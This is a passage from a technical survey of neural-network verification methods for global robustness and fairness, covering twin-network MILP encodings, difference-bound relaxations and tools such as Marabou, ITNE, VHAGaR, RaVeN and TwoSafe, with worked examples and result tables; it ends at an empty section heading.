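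For robustness, cond requires every feature to differ by at most its tolerance. For fairness, it requires the sensitive attributes to differ and limits how much the other attributes can differ.

For example, a classifier with one input x and two scores, x and 0, changes its label at x = 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With κ = 0.75, the property holds for any ε up to ln 3, because every confident input is more than ln 3 from the boundary. A network that is never confident satisfies the property vacuously, a weakness similar to the problem with ⊥. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this but regard it as a separate problem, since a network that is accurate but rarely confident has badly calibrated probabilities.

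### Verifying the confidence-based property with Marabou

Athavale and colleagues implemented their method on top of Marabou, a verifier that searches for neuron values satisfying a list of constraints. Marabou is complete for piecewise linear functions, which are made of finitely many linear pieces, such as ReLU and max. They use it to search for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs that satisfies cond, with conf(f(x)) > κ and different labels. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Marabou has no constraint for "different labels", so they run a separate query for each label i, in which output i is the largest in one copy of the network but not in the other.

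Softmax causes more trouble because it is not piecewise linear. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zᵢ) leaves 1 in the numerator and, in the denominator, 1 plus n − 1 terms of the form exp(zⱼ − zᵢ). Let g be the gap between zᵢ and the highest other score. The largest of the n − 1 terms is exp(−g), so their sum lies between exp(−g) and (n − 1)·exp(−g). This gives

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−g)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

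Both bounds depend only on g. They are values of the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), at t = g − ln(n − 1) for the lower bound and t = g for the upper. (The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign before the logarithm, which would put it above the upper bound.)

The sigmoid is a curve, so they replace it with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it. Marabou also lacks an if-then-else construct for choosing the right segment. The left half of the sigmoid curves upwards, so the maximum of its segments always picks the right one, and the right half curves downwards, so the minimum does. With two segments on each side, q₁ to q₄, the formula is

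S = min(max(0, q₁, q₂), 0.5) + max(min(1, q₃, q₄), 0.5) − 0.5.

The second term is 0.5 to the left of zero and cancels the −0.5, which leaves the first term. The first term is 0.5 to the right of zero and cancels the −0.5 there, which leaves the second.

The verifier uses the lower bound as its estimate of the confidence. Athavale and colleagues prove that, for the highest-scoring label, this estimate is too low by at most

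b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2d,

where d is the error of the straight segments. Ignoring d, b is 0 for two outputs, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a network at confidence κ, they run the query at κ − b. The proof also requires the estimated confidence to exceed 0.5, which ensures that the approximate network picks the same label as the real one. With ten outputs, κ − b exceeds 0.5 only if κ is above 1, so no certificate is possible. They describe the method as suitable for two to five outputs.

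The margin of 0.17 is a worst case that occurs when the confidence is near one half. With three outputs and a true confidence of 0.95, the lower bound is at least 0.905 (again ignoring d), so a margin of 0.045 is enough.

Raising κ only removes pairs from consideration, so a property that holds at one threshold also holds at every higher one. A binary search can therefore find the smallest confidence threshold that the method can certify. The search begins at 0.5 and stops if the proof succeeds. Otherwise it tries 0.75 and keeps halving the remaining interval until it has found this threshold to the nearest 0.05.

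### Results on four small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks of up to 50 neurons, one each to predict whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk (German Credit), whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS) and whether a law student will pass the bar exam (Law School). For robustness, they varied the input distance from 0.001 to 1.0 and the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The German Credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and was provably robust above 0.75, even for large input distances. The binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

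Such easy proofs call for some caution, because a network that gives everybody the same label is robust at any distance and any threshold. It may even look accurate, since predicting a pass for everybody is right 94% of the time if 94% of the students in a dataset pass the exam.

The fairness results were more mixed:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
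| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proof | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proof | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proof | 171 min |

For gender, the COMPAS network had counterexamples at every threshold tried. For ethnicity, the only proof took almost three hours and covers only predictions made with confidence above 0.999. Because the network has three outputs, a counterexample may come from error in the softmax approximation. Running the real network on the counterexample that Marabou found gave a confidence of 0.969. For ethnicity, the network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the method cannot decide for thresholds in between.

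The approach often fails on larger networks. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, reran the 2024 tool with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. It took about two seconds on a tiny law school network. On a particle classifier with 80 ReLUs and five outputs, it reported false counterexamples at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and ran out of time at 0.99. It ran out of time at all three thresholds on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, and always ran out of memory on an activity-recognition network with 500 ReLUs. The softmax approximation caused the false counterexamples, and the size of the product networks caused the other failures. Their new tool, TwoSafe, succeeded in many of these cases by bounding the difference between the two executions directly.

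TwoSafe replaces the requirement that confidence exceed κ with the condition g > ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This condition is linear in the scores, so TwoSafe does not need to approximate softmax with line segments. By the upper bound above, every input with confidence greater than κ meets the condition, so proofs remain sound. Some inputs with lower confidence also meet it, so false alarms are possible. With five outputs and κ = 0.9, for instance, an input can meet the condition with a confidence of only 0.69.

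The same paper weakens the property by requiring equal labels only when the network is confident about both inputs. The weaker property suits a system that refers low-confidence predictions to a person. For the classifier with scores x and 0 and κ = 0.75, confident inputs with different labels are more than 2.20 apart, so the weaker property holds for any ε up to 2.20, twice the earlier limit. On the activity-recognition network with ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the weaker property in 11 seconds but ran out of time on the original property.

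### The running example with separate bounds for each copy

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], has no softmax, yet an ordinary verifier still loses most of the precision when it bounds f(x) − f(x′) for inputs at most 0.1 apart. The exact bound is 0.1.

Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range [0, 1], so each copy's output lies in [0, 2] and the difference is at most 2. This bound is loose partly because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) cannot both equal 1. A perfect single-execution verifier would find the exact output range, [0, 1], and reduce the bound to 1. A difference of 1 requires inputs such as x = 1 and x′ = 0, which are much more than 0.1 apart, but subtracting the two ranges does not use the distance between the inputs.

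Adding that distance as a constraint does not improve the bound when each ReLU has its own triangle relaxation. The linear program contains both copies, the relaxations of the four ReLUs, and the constraint −0.1 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 0.1. The triangles limit ReLU(x) to at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) to at most (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 for every x. They also require the sum of the two ReLUs to be at least |x|, so the relaxed copy can output anything between |x| and 1. The largest possible difference is therefore 1 − |x′|, which is 1 when x′ = 0.

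The program reaches this bound at x = x′ = 0, where the input constraint is slack, with one copy's output at the top of its allowed range and the other's at the bottom. The input constraint limits the distance between x and x′, but the two copies can still take different points in their triangles. The bound therefore stays at 1 even when ε = 0, although two executions on the same input are identical. In general, this kind of linear program cannot prove a bound smaller than the largest gap between the highest and lowest relaxed outputs for a single input.

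Athavale and colleagues give a similar example in their 2026 paper, using zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move. Each unstable ReLU adds a new direction for its approximation error. They feed identical inputs to two copies of a network with one unstable ReLU. Because each copy has its own error direction, the errors don't cancel when they subtract one output from the other, and the bound on the difference is again 1 when the true difference is 0.

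A complete verifier would run the real network on the candidate pair, find that both outputs are 0 and start splitting. Once it has fixed the signs of x and x′, both copies are linear, and the input constraint gives a bound of at most 0.1 in each of the four cases. To get a tighter bound without splitting, the program would need constraints that tie the hidden neurons of one copy to those of the other.

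## Exact encodings of twin networks

The linear program for the running example gave a bound of 1 because it allowed each ReLU to take any point in its triangle. The binary variables that Tjeng and colleagues used for one execution make each ReLU exact, and they also work for two copies of a network at once. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) whose optimum is the exact worst-case difference between the outputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, credit this side-by-side encoding to Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that Marabou later improved on.

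### The program for two copies

As before, c is the input of a ReLU, d is its output, and l and u are bounds on c. Primes mark the second copy. For a network with one output, the program maximises

f(x) − f(x′)

subject to these constraints:

- x and x′ lie in D, and −ε ≤ xⱼ − x′ⱼ ≤ ε for every coordinate j (the input link).
- In every layer, c = W·p + b and c′ = W·p′ + b, where p and p′ hold the outputs of the previous layer (the affine steps).
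- For every unstable ReLU in the first copy, d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·a and d ≤ c − l(1 − a), with a ∈ {0, 1}.
- For every unstable ReLU in the second copy, the same four inequalities hold with c′, d′ and a separate binary variable a′.

A stable ReLU needs only d = 0 or d = c. The objective needs no absolute value, because swapping x and x′ flips the sign of the difference. The maximum is therefore the smallest δ for which global robustness holds.

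Encoding two copies of a network with n unstable ReLUs takes 2n binary variables. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of binary variables, so the second copy doubles the exponent.

### Solving the running example

For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1, the program has four binary variables: a for ReLU(x), b for ReLU(−x), and a′ and b′ for the second copy. Setting a = 1 forces x ≥ 0 and a = 0 forces x ≤ 0. For b it is the other way round. Four of the sixteen patterns leave both inputs some room to vary:

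| a, b, a′, b′ | Signs | f(x) − f(x′) | Largest value | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | x ≥ 0, x′ ≥ 0 | x − x′ | 0.1 | x = 0.1, x′ = 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | x ≥ 0, x′ ≤ 0 | x + x′ | 0.1 | x = 0.1, x′ = 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | x ≤ 0, x′ ≥ 0 | −x − x′ | 0.1 | x = −0.1, x′ = 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | x ≤ 0, x′ ≤ 0 | x′ − x | 0.1 | x = −0.1, x′ = 0 |

The other twelve patterns are also feasible. Each has a = b or a′ = b′, which forces the input of the corresponding copy to be 0. In eight of them x = 0, so the difference is −|x′|, which is never positive. In the other four, only x′ is forced to be 0, so the difference is |x|, which is at most 0.1. The maximum over all sixteen patterns is therefore 0.1, which is the exact answer.

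A solver can reach the answer without trying every pattern. It first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation's bound of 1. Branching on a gives two cases, each with a bound of 0.55. In the case a = 1, for instance, the first copy outputs at most x + (1 − x)/2, and the bound is reached at x = 0.1 and x′ = 0. Branching on b then gives bounds of 0.1 and 0 in each case, and the search ends after seven linear programs. The solver never has to branch on a′ or b′, because the objective pushes the second copy's output down and the triangles already require that output to be at least |x′|, its true value.

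### Difference variables at every layer

Wang and colleagues add two difference variables for every hidden neuron, Δc = c − c′ and Δd = d − d′. They call this the interleaving twin-network encoding (ITNE) and the version that links only the inputs and outputs the basic encoding. In an affine step, Δc is exactly W times the differences from the previous layer.

If every ReLU keeps its binary variables and the solver handles the whole network at once, the new variables do not change the answer, because the two copies of the network already determine their values. The new variables help when the verifier splits the problem into parts or relaxes some of it.

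Cutting moves through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it takes a piece made up of only the last few layers that lead to it, in both copies, and computes the ranges of the neuron's value and of its difference between the copies. These ranges become the input ranges for later pieces. With the basic encoding, a piece could pass on only the range of each neuron in each copy, so the information that the two copies had been close would be lost.

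An example from the paper shows how much this matters. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and each may change by at most 0.1. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The exact MILP shows that the output can change by at most 0.2. Cutting the basic encoding after the hidden layer keeps only the bounds of 0 and 1.5 on h₁ and h₂, which gives a bound of 1.5 on the output change. Cutting the interleaved encoding there also keeps the bound of 0.15 on the change in each of h₁ and h₂, which lowers the bound on the output change to 0.3. The remaining error comes from treating the two changes as independent. They cannot both reach their limits in the directions that give 0.3, because h₁ rises by 0.15 only when both inputs rise by 0.1, while h₂ falls by 0.15 only when x₁ rises and x₂ falls.

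Instead of cutting the network, one can relax every ReLU in it. With difference variables, this gives a bound of 0.275. For the basic encoding, Wang and colleagues report a range of −2.85 to 1.5, but they also bound each relaxed output between 0 and 1.44, which limits the difference to 1.44. Their claim that their range is 10.9 times too loose is therefore exaggerated, although 1.44 is still about seven times the exact value.

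The full algorithm combines cutting with relaxation. It relaxes each ReLU in the first copy with the usual triangle and replaces the link between Δc and Δd with two straight lines. It keeps a fixed number of neurons exact, chosen by the largest error that relaxing each one could cause. For the triangle, this error is its greatest height, −lu/(u − l), so a ReLU with input range [−1, 1] scores 0.5 and one with range [−0.1, 1] scores 0.09. For the difference, the score is the largest possible size of Δc. The algorithm is therefore sound but not complete, unless every neuron stays exact and the network is not cut.

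Wang and colleagues tested it on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with an input change of 0.001, and on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a change of 2/255 in every pixel. They encoded half of the neurons exactly in the fuel networks and 30 neurons per layer in the digit networks. The true bound for the larger networks is unknown, so the table gives a lower bound found by attacking the images in the dataset.

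| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | ITNE algorithm | True bound | ITNE bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 (digits) | – | – | 4.8 h | at least 0.347 | 0.578 |
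| 3,872 (digits) | – | – | 3.3 h | at least 0.453 | 0.874 |
| 5,824 (digits) | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

The caption in the paper swaps the two exact methods, so the order here follows its text. The digit rows are for one of the network's ten outputs. Doubling the network from 16 to 32 neurons multiplied the MILP's time by more than 90, and with 64 neurons it did not finish within a day. The ITNE bounds were 13% to 40% too high wherever the true value is known. On the largest network, the upper bound is almost three times the lower one, and it is unclear from these numbers which is further from the true value. Boetius and Leue say that their auxiliary networks do not remove the need for specialised techniques like ITNE.

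### The smallest confidence that protects a label

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use two copies to answer a question about labels. Given a label i and a type of perturbation, how confident must the network be in i before no such perturbation can change its answer? They measure confidence by the gap between the score of i and the highest other score, written gᵢ(x). For a threshold γ (the paper uses δ), the property is

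∀x, and every allowed perturbation x′ of x: gᵢ(x) ≥ γ ⇒ class(f(x′)) = i.

The tool VHAGaR computes the smallest γ for which this holds. For the classifier with scores x and 0, and perturbations of up to 0.1, the smallest γ for the first label is 0.1, because no such perturbation can move an input larger than 0.1 to the boundary at 0. A MILP can encode the score gap exactly, but it has to approximate softmax.

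A MILP solver cannot directly handle the "for all" in this property, so VHAGaR searches for the input that the network classifies most confidently but whose label some perturbation can still change. For each wrong label t, it maximises γ subject to the score of i exceeding every other score by at least γ in the first copy and t having the highest score in the second. The required threshold is the largest maximum over all t, plus a tiny constant for numerical precision.

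### Removing binary variables

VHAGaR supports changes of up to ε in every pixel and other perturbations such as brightening an image, blackening a square or shifting the image sideways. Many of these perturbations make parts of the two executions identical or determine which execution has the larger value.

The paper's example is a 4 × 4 image in which the perturbation blackens the top left pixel. The first layer has four ReLUs, each reading a different quarter of the image. Three of them do not read the blackened pixel, so they have the same value in both copies, and each pair can share one binary variable. The fourth has a positive weight on that pixel, so its value cannot rise. VHAGaR adds d ≥ d′ and a ≥ a′ for it, which rules out the combination a = 0, a′ = 1. In the next layer, one ReLU has a positive weight on this neuron and the other a negative one, so the first cannot rise and the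 second cannot fall. These relations reduce the number of settings of the twelve binary variables from 2¹² = 4,096 to 2³ · 3³ = 216, because three pairs have two possible settings each and the other three have three.

The same reasoning applies to the running example if the perturbation may only increase x. The first ReLU's output then cannot decrease and the second's cannot increase, so a ≤ a′ and b ≥ b′. This rules out the pattern in the second row of the table, where x is positive and x′ is negative. If x may move either way, neither relation holds in general.

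When the perturbation does not determine the order of two matching neurons, VHAGaR compares their ranges. If the ranges do not determine the order either, it may solve two further optimisation problems, for the largest and smallest values of d − d′, stopping each one as soon as the sign is clear. Once a layer yields no relations, it does not check deeper layers. Missing a relation slows verification but does not affect correctness, because the exact constraints already imply every relation it adds.

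### Attacks as lower bounds

Any input whose label a perturbation can change gives a lower bound on the threshold. General-purpose solvers are slow to find inputs that give good bounds, so VHAGaR runs an attack on graphics processors while it builds the MILP. An ordinary attack searches for a harmful perturbation of one given image, but VHAGaR's attack also searches for the images. It begins with 10,000 images that the network labels i, chosen to cover a wide range of confidences. Gradient steps then change each image and its perturbation together, to raise the confidence in i on the image while the perturbed version gets the label t. In a small example, six images with starting confidences of 1 through 6 all end at 2, the true optimum.

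VHAGaR gives the solver the best result as a constraint, so the solver can discard every case that cannot beat it. It also gives the solver starting values for some ReLUs' binary variables as hints. The value is 1 if the ReLU is active in more than 95% of the successful images, and 0 if it is inactive in more than 95%. The solver can change these values, so a bad hint can only slow it down.

### How close VHAGaR gets

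Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen gave each run three hours on a server with eight graphics processors, so the times are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a four-core machine. The results below are averages over pairs of labels, expressed as percentages of the highest confidence the network can assign to the label. The fourth column gives the highest confidence on any image in the dataset.

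| Network | Perturbation | Threshold lies between | Highest in dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | Every pixel, up to 0.1 | 80% and 81% | 73% | 0.4 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 23% and 44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Blackened 9 × 9 square | 36% and 36% | 30% | 1.2 min |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 25% and 25% | 42% | 4.9 min |
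| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 550 neurons | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 30% and 59% | 46% | 178 min |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), 664 neurons | Any change in a 9 × 9 square | 51% and 62% | 43% | 63 min |

Network size does not predict verification time well. On the same perturbation, verification took five minutes for the largest network but did not finish in three hours for one a quarter of its size. It also timed out for a network of 20 neurons on contrast changes, which make the constraints quadratic because they multiply every unknown pixel by an unknown factor.

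The average gap between VHAGaR's two bounds was 1.9, apparently in units of score, against 154.7 for Marabou. Much of that difference comes from uninformative upper bounds. Every upper bound reported for Marabou in the main comparison is above 100% of the highest confidence the network can reach, and a threshold of 100% is safe by definition, apart from the precision constant. The comparison with VHAGaR's own plain MILP is more informative. When the perturbation blackened a 3 × 3 square, VHAGaR found the exact threshold for the 550-neuron MNIST network, 9%, in 0.9 minutes. The plain MILP ran for three hours and only narrowed it to between 4% and 24%. The MILP with the relations between the copies, but without the attack, also took 0.9 minutes. Over all the runs, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the plain MILP but only 1.7 times faster than the version without the attack, so most of the gain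 came from the relations. The attack mainly helps early on, producing the first useful lower bound 6.7 times sooner.

A more serious weakness is that an exact threshold can be too high to be useful. For the 550-neuron MNIST network and the blackened 9 × 9 square, the threshold is 36%, while the most confident image in the dataset reaches about 30%, so the guarantee is true but covers hardly any real digits. Across all experiments, the upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset. The thresholds are high partly because the property covers every possible image, including noise, and the network may be very confident about noise on which it is easily fooled. Nobody has a formal description of meaningful images that would let a verifier exclude the rest.

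The thresholds can still help compare weaknesses. On the same network, a black 5 × 5 square can never turn a 5 into a 4 if the score gap is above 2, but the gap must be above 13 to rule out turning the 5 into a 0.

### What an unfinished search still proves

Both teams used the commercial solver Gurobi, which maintains a lower and an upper bound on the optimum. The best feasible solution found so far gives the lower bound, and the relaxations of the unexplored cases give the upper bound. The search ends when the two meet. If the user stops it earlier, the solver reports both bounds.

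Suppose the search on the running example stops after the first branching. The upper bound is 0.55, which proves global robustness for every δ from 0.55 upwards. The point x = 0.1, x′ = 0 is a real pair with a difference of 0.1, which refutes robustness for every δ below 0.1. Values in between remain undecided. A user with a fixed δ therefore never needs the exact optimum, because the search can stop as soon as the upper bound falls to δ or the lower bound exceeds it.

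Whether exactness is worth the extra computation therefore depends on how loose a bound δ allows. Wang and colleagues study a simulated car that follows another and uses a network to estimate the distance from camera images. They show from the controller that the car stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They allow 0.0730 for the network's error on clean images, the largest error in their dataset, which leaves 0.067 for the effect of changing each pixel by up to 2/255. The ITNE algorithm bounds that effect by 0.0568, so the car is safe, and an exact answer could only have confirmed this. If the bound had been 18% looser, the proof would have failed. However, 0.0730 is not a proven limit, so the argument as a whole is weaker than the bound on the network. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. With attacks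 of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

Exact methods are the better choice for small networks, where the MILP took at most 74 seconds and avoided an overestimate of up to 40%. They also suit larger networks when the perturbation leaves most neurons equal or ordered across the copies.

Another exact method needs only one input at a time. The Lipschitz constant K of a ReLU network is its steepest slope anywhere in the domain, so K·ε is a valid δ. The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, a 2020 method by Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis that computes K exactly by integer programming. For the running example, K is 1 and K·ε gives the exact answer of 0.1. K·ε can be larger than necessary, because the steepest part may be shorter than ε. The function g(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) also has K = 1, so for ε = 1.5 the product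 is 1.5, but g never changes by more than 1.

Some newer tools use exact encodings for part of the problem and relax the rest. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies this idea to local robustness with BaVerLy, a tool that checks the neighbourhoods of several images together and runs a separate MILP for any neighbourhood it flags as possibly not robust. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces LUCID, which compares two networks on the same input, one trained on a full dataset and the other on the same data without one person's record. If the two networks always agree above some level of confidence, labels given above that level reveal nothing about whether any one record was in the data, and only the less confident answers need random noise.

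There is one such network for every record, often several thousand, so LUCID groups similar ones into a single "hyper-network" and splits the group when the result is too loose. It bounds the differences between matching neurons, much as ITNE does, and relaxes the neurons whose differences are small. This slightly overestimates the confidence level, which is safe but adds noise to a few more answers than necessary. On four datasets, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average with the strictest privacy guarantee. Standard methods that add noise during training lowered it by 12.7%, but their guarantee covers any dataset, while LUCID's covers only the one given.

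SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, uses no binary variables. It solves linear programs over both copies of the network and the difference variables, and splits undecided problems by the sign of a difference. It gives up completeness to run faster.

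## Carrying bounds on the difference through the layers

SABRE's linear program needs linear inequalities that limit how a ReLU can change the gap between two executions. Separate triangle relaxations for each execution do not provide them.

As in the twin-network encodings, Δc = c − c′ is the difference between a neuron's two inputs, and Δd = ReLU(c) − ReLU(c′) is the difference between its two outputs.

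### What a ReLU does to a gap

Suppose Δc ≥ 0, so that c ≥ c′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so ReLU(c) ≥ ReLU(c′) and Δd ≥ 0. Its slope is also never more than 1, so the outputs cannot be further apart than the inputs, and Δd ≤ Δc. If Δc ≤ 0, swapping the copies gives Δc ≤ Δd ≤ 0. Both cases together read

min(0, Δc) ≤ Δd ≤ max(0, Δc).

A ReLU can therefore keep, shrink or close the gap between two inputs, but it cannot widen the gap or reverse its sign. For example, the inputs 0.1 and 0 stay 0.1 apart, 0.04 and −0.06 come out 0.04 apart, and 0 and −0.1 come out equal. If we know only Δc, no tighter bound holds.

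When the sign of Δc is known, this fact is a pair of linear inequalities. Otherwise Δc ranges over an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, where l and u bound the difference, not the neuron's own value. The possible pairs (Δc, Δd) then fill two triangles that touch only at the origin, a shape a linear program cannot describe.

The remedy is to join the corners. The function max(0, Δc) is convex, so between l and u it never rises above the straight line joining its end values, 0 at Δc = l and u at Δc = u. The function min(0, Δc) is concave and never falls below the line joining its end values, l and 0. These two lines are

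l(u − Δc)/(u − l) ≤ Δd ≤ u(Δc − l)/(u − l).

Between l and u, the lines enclose the smallest convex region containing both triangles. The error is largest at Δc = 0, where the outputs must be equal but the lines allow a difference of up to −lu/(u − l) in either direction. For l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, that is 0.05.

The same expression gave the height of a neuron's triangle, but there l and u were the neuron's own bounds, which don't depend on how close the two executions are. The error in the difference shrinks in proportion to the gap between the executions, so the method works best on small perturbations.

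Wang and colleagues use one formula for every case by first replacing l with min(0, l) and u with max(0, u). For Δc in [0.02, 0.1], this gives the correct bounds 0 ≤ Δd ≤ Δc. Without the replacement, the upper line would be 0 at Δc = 0.02, where the true difference can be 0.02, so the verifier would be unsound.

### Two lines for the running example

For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with ε = 0.1, the difference Δx = x − x′ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The input difference is Δx at the first neuron and −Δx at the second, so both have l = −0.1 and u = 0.1.

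Interval arithmetic on the differences puts Δd₁ and Δd₂ in [−0.1, 0.1] and their sum in [−0.2, 0.2]. A sum of 0.2 would need Δx = 0.1 at the first neuron and Δx = −0.1 at the second.

The two lines keep track of Δx. Their upper halves are

Δd₁ ≤ 0.05 + Δx/2 and Δd₂ ≤ 0.05 − Δx/2.

Adding the upper lines cancels Δx and leaves f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 0.1. The lower lines give f(x) − f(x′) ≥ −0.1 in the same way. The resulting bound on |f(x) − f(x′)| is 0.1, which is exact and requires no splitting.

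| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on each copy | 2 |
| Exact output range of each copy | 1 |
| Triangles in both copies, with the inputs linked | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic on the differences | 0.2 |
| Two lines per difference | 0.1 |
| True value | 0.1 |

The two bounds that use differences are 2ε and ε. They also hold for inputs outside [−1, 1], since neither calculation used the domain.

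### RaVeN

RaVeN (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) is a verifier built on these bounds. Fukuda and colleagues run it on every problem and subproblem in SABRE. In their description, RaVeN starts with every coordinate of the input difference in [−ε, ε]. Each affine step multiplies the differences by the weights, and each ReLU step applies the two lines, using the bounds on Δc from the preceding affine step. After the last layer, RaVeN compares the range of the output difference with δ. If the range is too wide, it returns a candidate counterexample for SABRE to check on the real network.

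RaVeN passes on linear bounds as well as numeric ones. With numeric bounds alone, the cancellation in the running example would be lost at the first ReLU.

The three-ReLU network of Wang and colleagues, ReLU(h₁ − h₂) with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), shows two layers of this at work. Its hidden neurons have input differences of up to 0.15, so intervals bound the change in h₁ − h₂ by 0.3. The lines bound it by

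(1.5Δx₁ − 0.5Δx₂)/2 + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

If the last ReLU uses the interval range [−0.3, 0.3] for its l and u, its upper line gives (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275, which is their bound. The tighter range [−0.25, 0.25] gives 0.25. The remaining error of 0.05 comes from a single neuron, h₁. At the worst point, Δx₁ = 0.1 and Δx₂ = −0.1, the inputs of h₁ differ by 0.05, so its outputs can differ by at most 0.05, but the upper line allows 0.1.

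RaVeN also uses each copy's own bounds. Call a ReLU active if its input is never negative, and inactive if its input is never positive. The state of the neuron in each copy then determines what to use for Δd:

| First copy | Second copy | Output difference Δd |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | Δc |
| Active | Inactive | c |
| Inactive | Active | −c′ |
| Unstable | Inactive | d, within the first copy's linear bounds |
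| Inactive | Unstable | −d′, within the second copy's linear bounds |
| Unstable | Active | d − c′ |
| Active | Unstable | c − d′ |
| Unstable | Unstable | d − d′, and the two lines |

The first row matters because the inputs can differ while both outputs are 0. In the running example on the smaller domain [0.5, 1], ReLU(−x) is inactive in both copies, so its output difference is exactly 0, although the two lines alone would allow it to reach 0.1. The other neuron is active in both copies, so f(x) − f(x′) = Δx.

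For global robustness, a neuron initially has the same bounds in both copies, so only the rows of the table with two equal states can occur. The mixed rows become useful when the copies have different input regions or when a split has constrained one copy more than the other.

### Ancestry in differential verification

These techniques were first used to compare two different networks on the same input, such as a trained network and a compressed version with rounded weights. ReluDiff (2020) carried numerical bounds on the difference between matching neurons, and Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replaced them with sloping bounds. Fukuda and colleagues credit RaVeN's two lines to Wang and colleagues, but the same lines already appear in NeuroDiff, with a proof. When two networks receive the same input, the difference starts at 0 and comes from the weights. It is given by Δc = W·Δd +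 (W − W′)·d′, where Δd and d′ come from the previous layer. For global robustness the weights are equal, so the second term vanishes, but the difference starts at up to ε. Paulsen and Wang give an example that compares a network with four hidden neurons to a copy with rounded weights. Bounding the two networks separately and subtracting gives a difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, and the sloping lines narrow it to between −1.97 and 1.42.

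### Differences as zonotopes

TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale and colleagues, builds on VeryDiff, a zonotope-based tool from this line of work that also compares two networks. Each direction in a zonotope has a symbol, ranging over [−1, 1], that gives how far a point moves along it. TwoSafe carries one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference, all built from the same symbols. When both copies receive the same input, the third zonotope starts at 0 and stays there through every layer. In the example where subtracting the two copies' zonotopes gave a bound of 1, this method gives the correct bound, 0.

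For global robustness the inputs differ, and choosing symbols for them turns out to be delicate. Take the domain [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1:

- With x = x′ = a, the analysis covers only identical inputs, so it is unsound.
- With separate symbols, x = a and x′ = a′, the difference ranges over [−2, 2] and the limit of 0.1 is lost.
- With x = a and x′ = a + 0.1b, the second input can reach 1.1, outside the domain, and the verifier may report counterexamples that do not count.

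Athavale and colleagues split the perturbation equally between the copies:

x = 0.95a + 0.05b, x′ = 0.95a + 0.05b′.

Both inputs now stay in [−1, 1], and their difference, 0.05b − 0.05b′, stays in [−0.1, 0.1]. Every permitted pair comes from some choice of a, b and b′, which the team checked with the proof assistant Isabelle. They call the result a halo because b and b′ let each input vary slightly around a shared point.

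They caution that some relational properties benefit less than others from tracking differences, especially in classification.

### Where the bounds become loose

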